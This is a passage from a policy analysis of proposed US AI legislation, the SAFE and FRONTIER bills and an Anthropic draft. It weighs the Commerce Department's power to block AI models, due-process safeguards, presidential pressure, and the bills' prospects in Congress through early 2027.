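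The secretary would need a reason to use the blocking power in SAFE or FRONTIER, and the company's best evidence against it in court would be a favorable report from government evaluators or a private verifier. Government evaluators may be more persuasive witnesses than private ones, since the secretary could hardly call them biased toward the company, but they are also easier for the White House to pressure. SAFE's sponsors promise due process, and a hearing before an independent judge within days would protect a company better than a full trial a year later. The power to limit how fast capabilities improve also needs care, because an order to one company, unlike a general rule that slows every developer, could decide who wins the market.

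The SAFE draft would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately but delay most of its other measures by 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, who objected that the delay was too long for the technology. The delay also means that for more than a year the secretary could stop a model without many of the standards and tests a judge could use to check the order. Congress could reduce this risk by making early emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless Commerce published its evidence.

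Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that a spokesperson said would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Limits on the power to block models would protect a company from a hostile president but also restrict a president with good reason to act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits because the June export order shut down two of its models, though the order is also evidence that the risk from a hostile president is real.

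A bill cannot fully deal with the reverse case if it leaves existing powers untouched. A president who found the new procedure too slow could have Commerce send another private export letter instead. Congress would have to specify that the new procedure is the only way to keep a model from American users on safety grounds.

### Prospects

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Hashim and colleagues expect more oversight hearings once Democrats take control of Congress that month.

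Trump could still veto a bill. He has more reason to accept new powers for the Commerce Department than limits on his control of it, so the provisions that protect the regulator may be the first that Congress drops in a negotiation.
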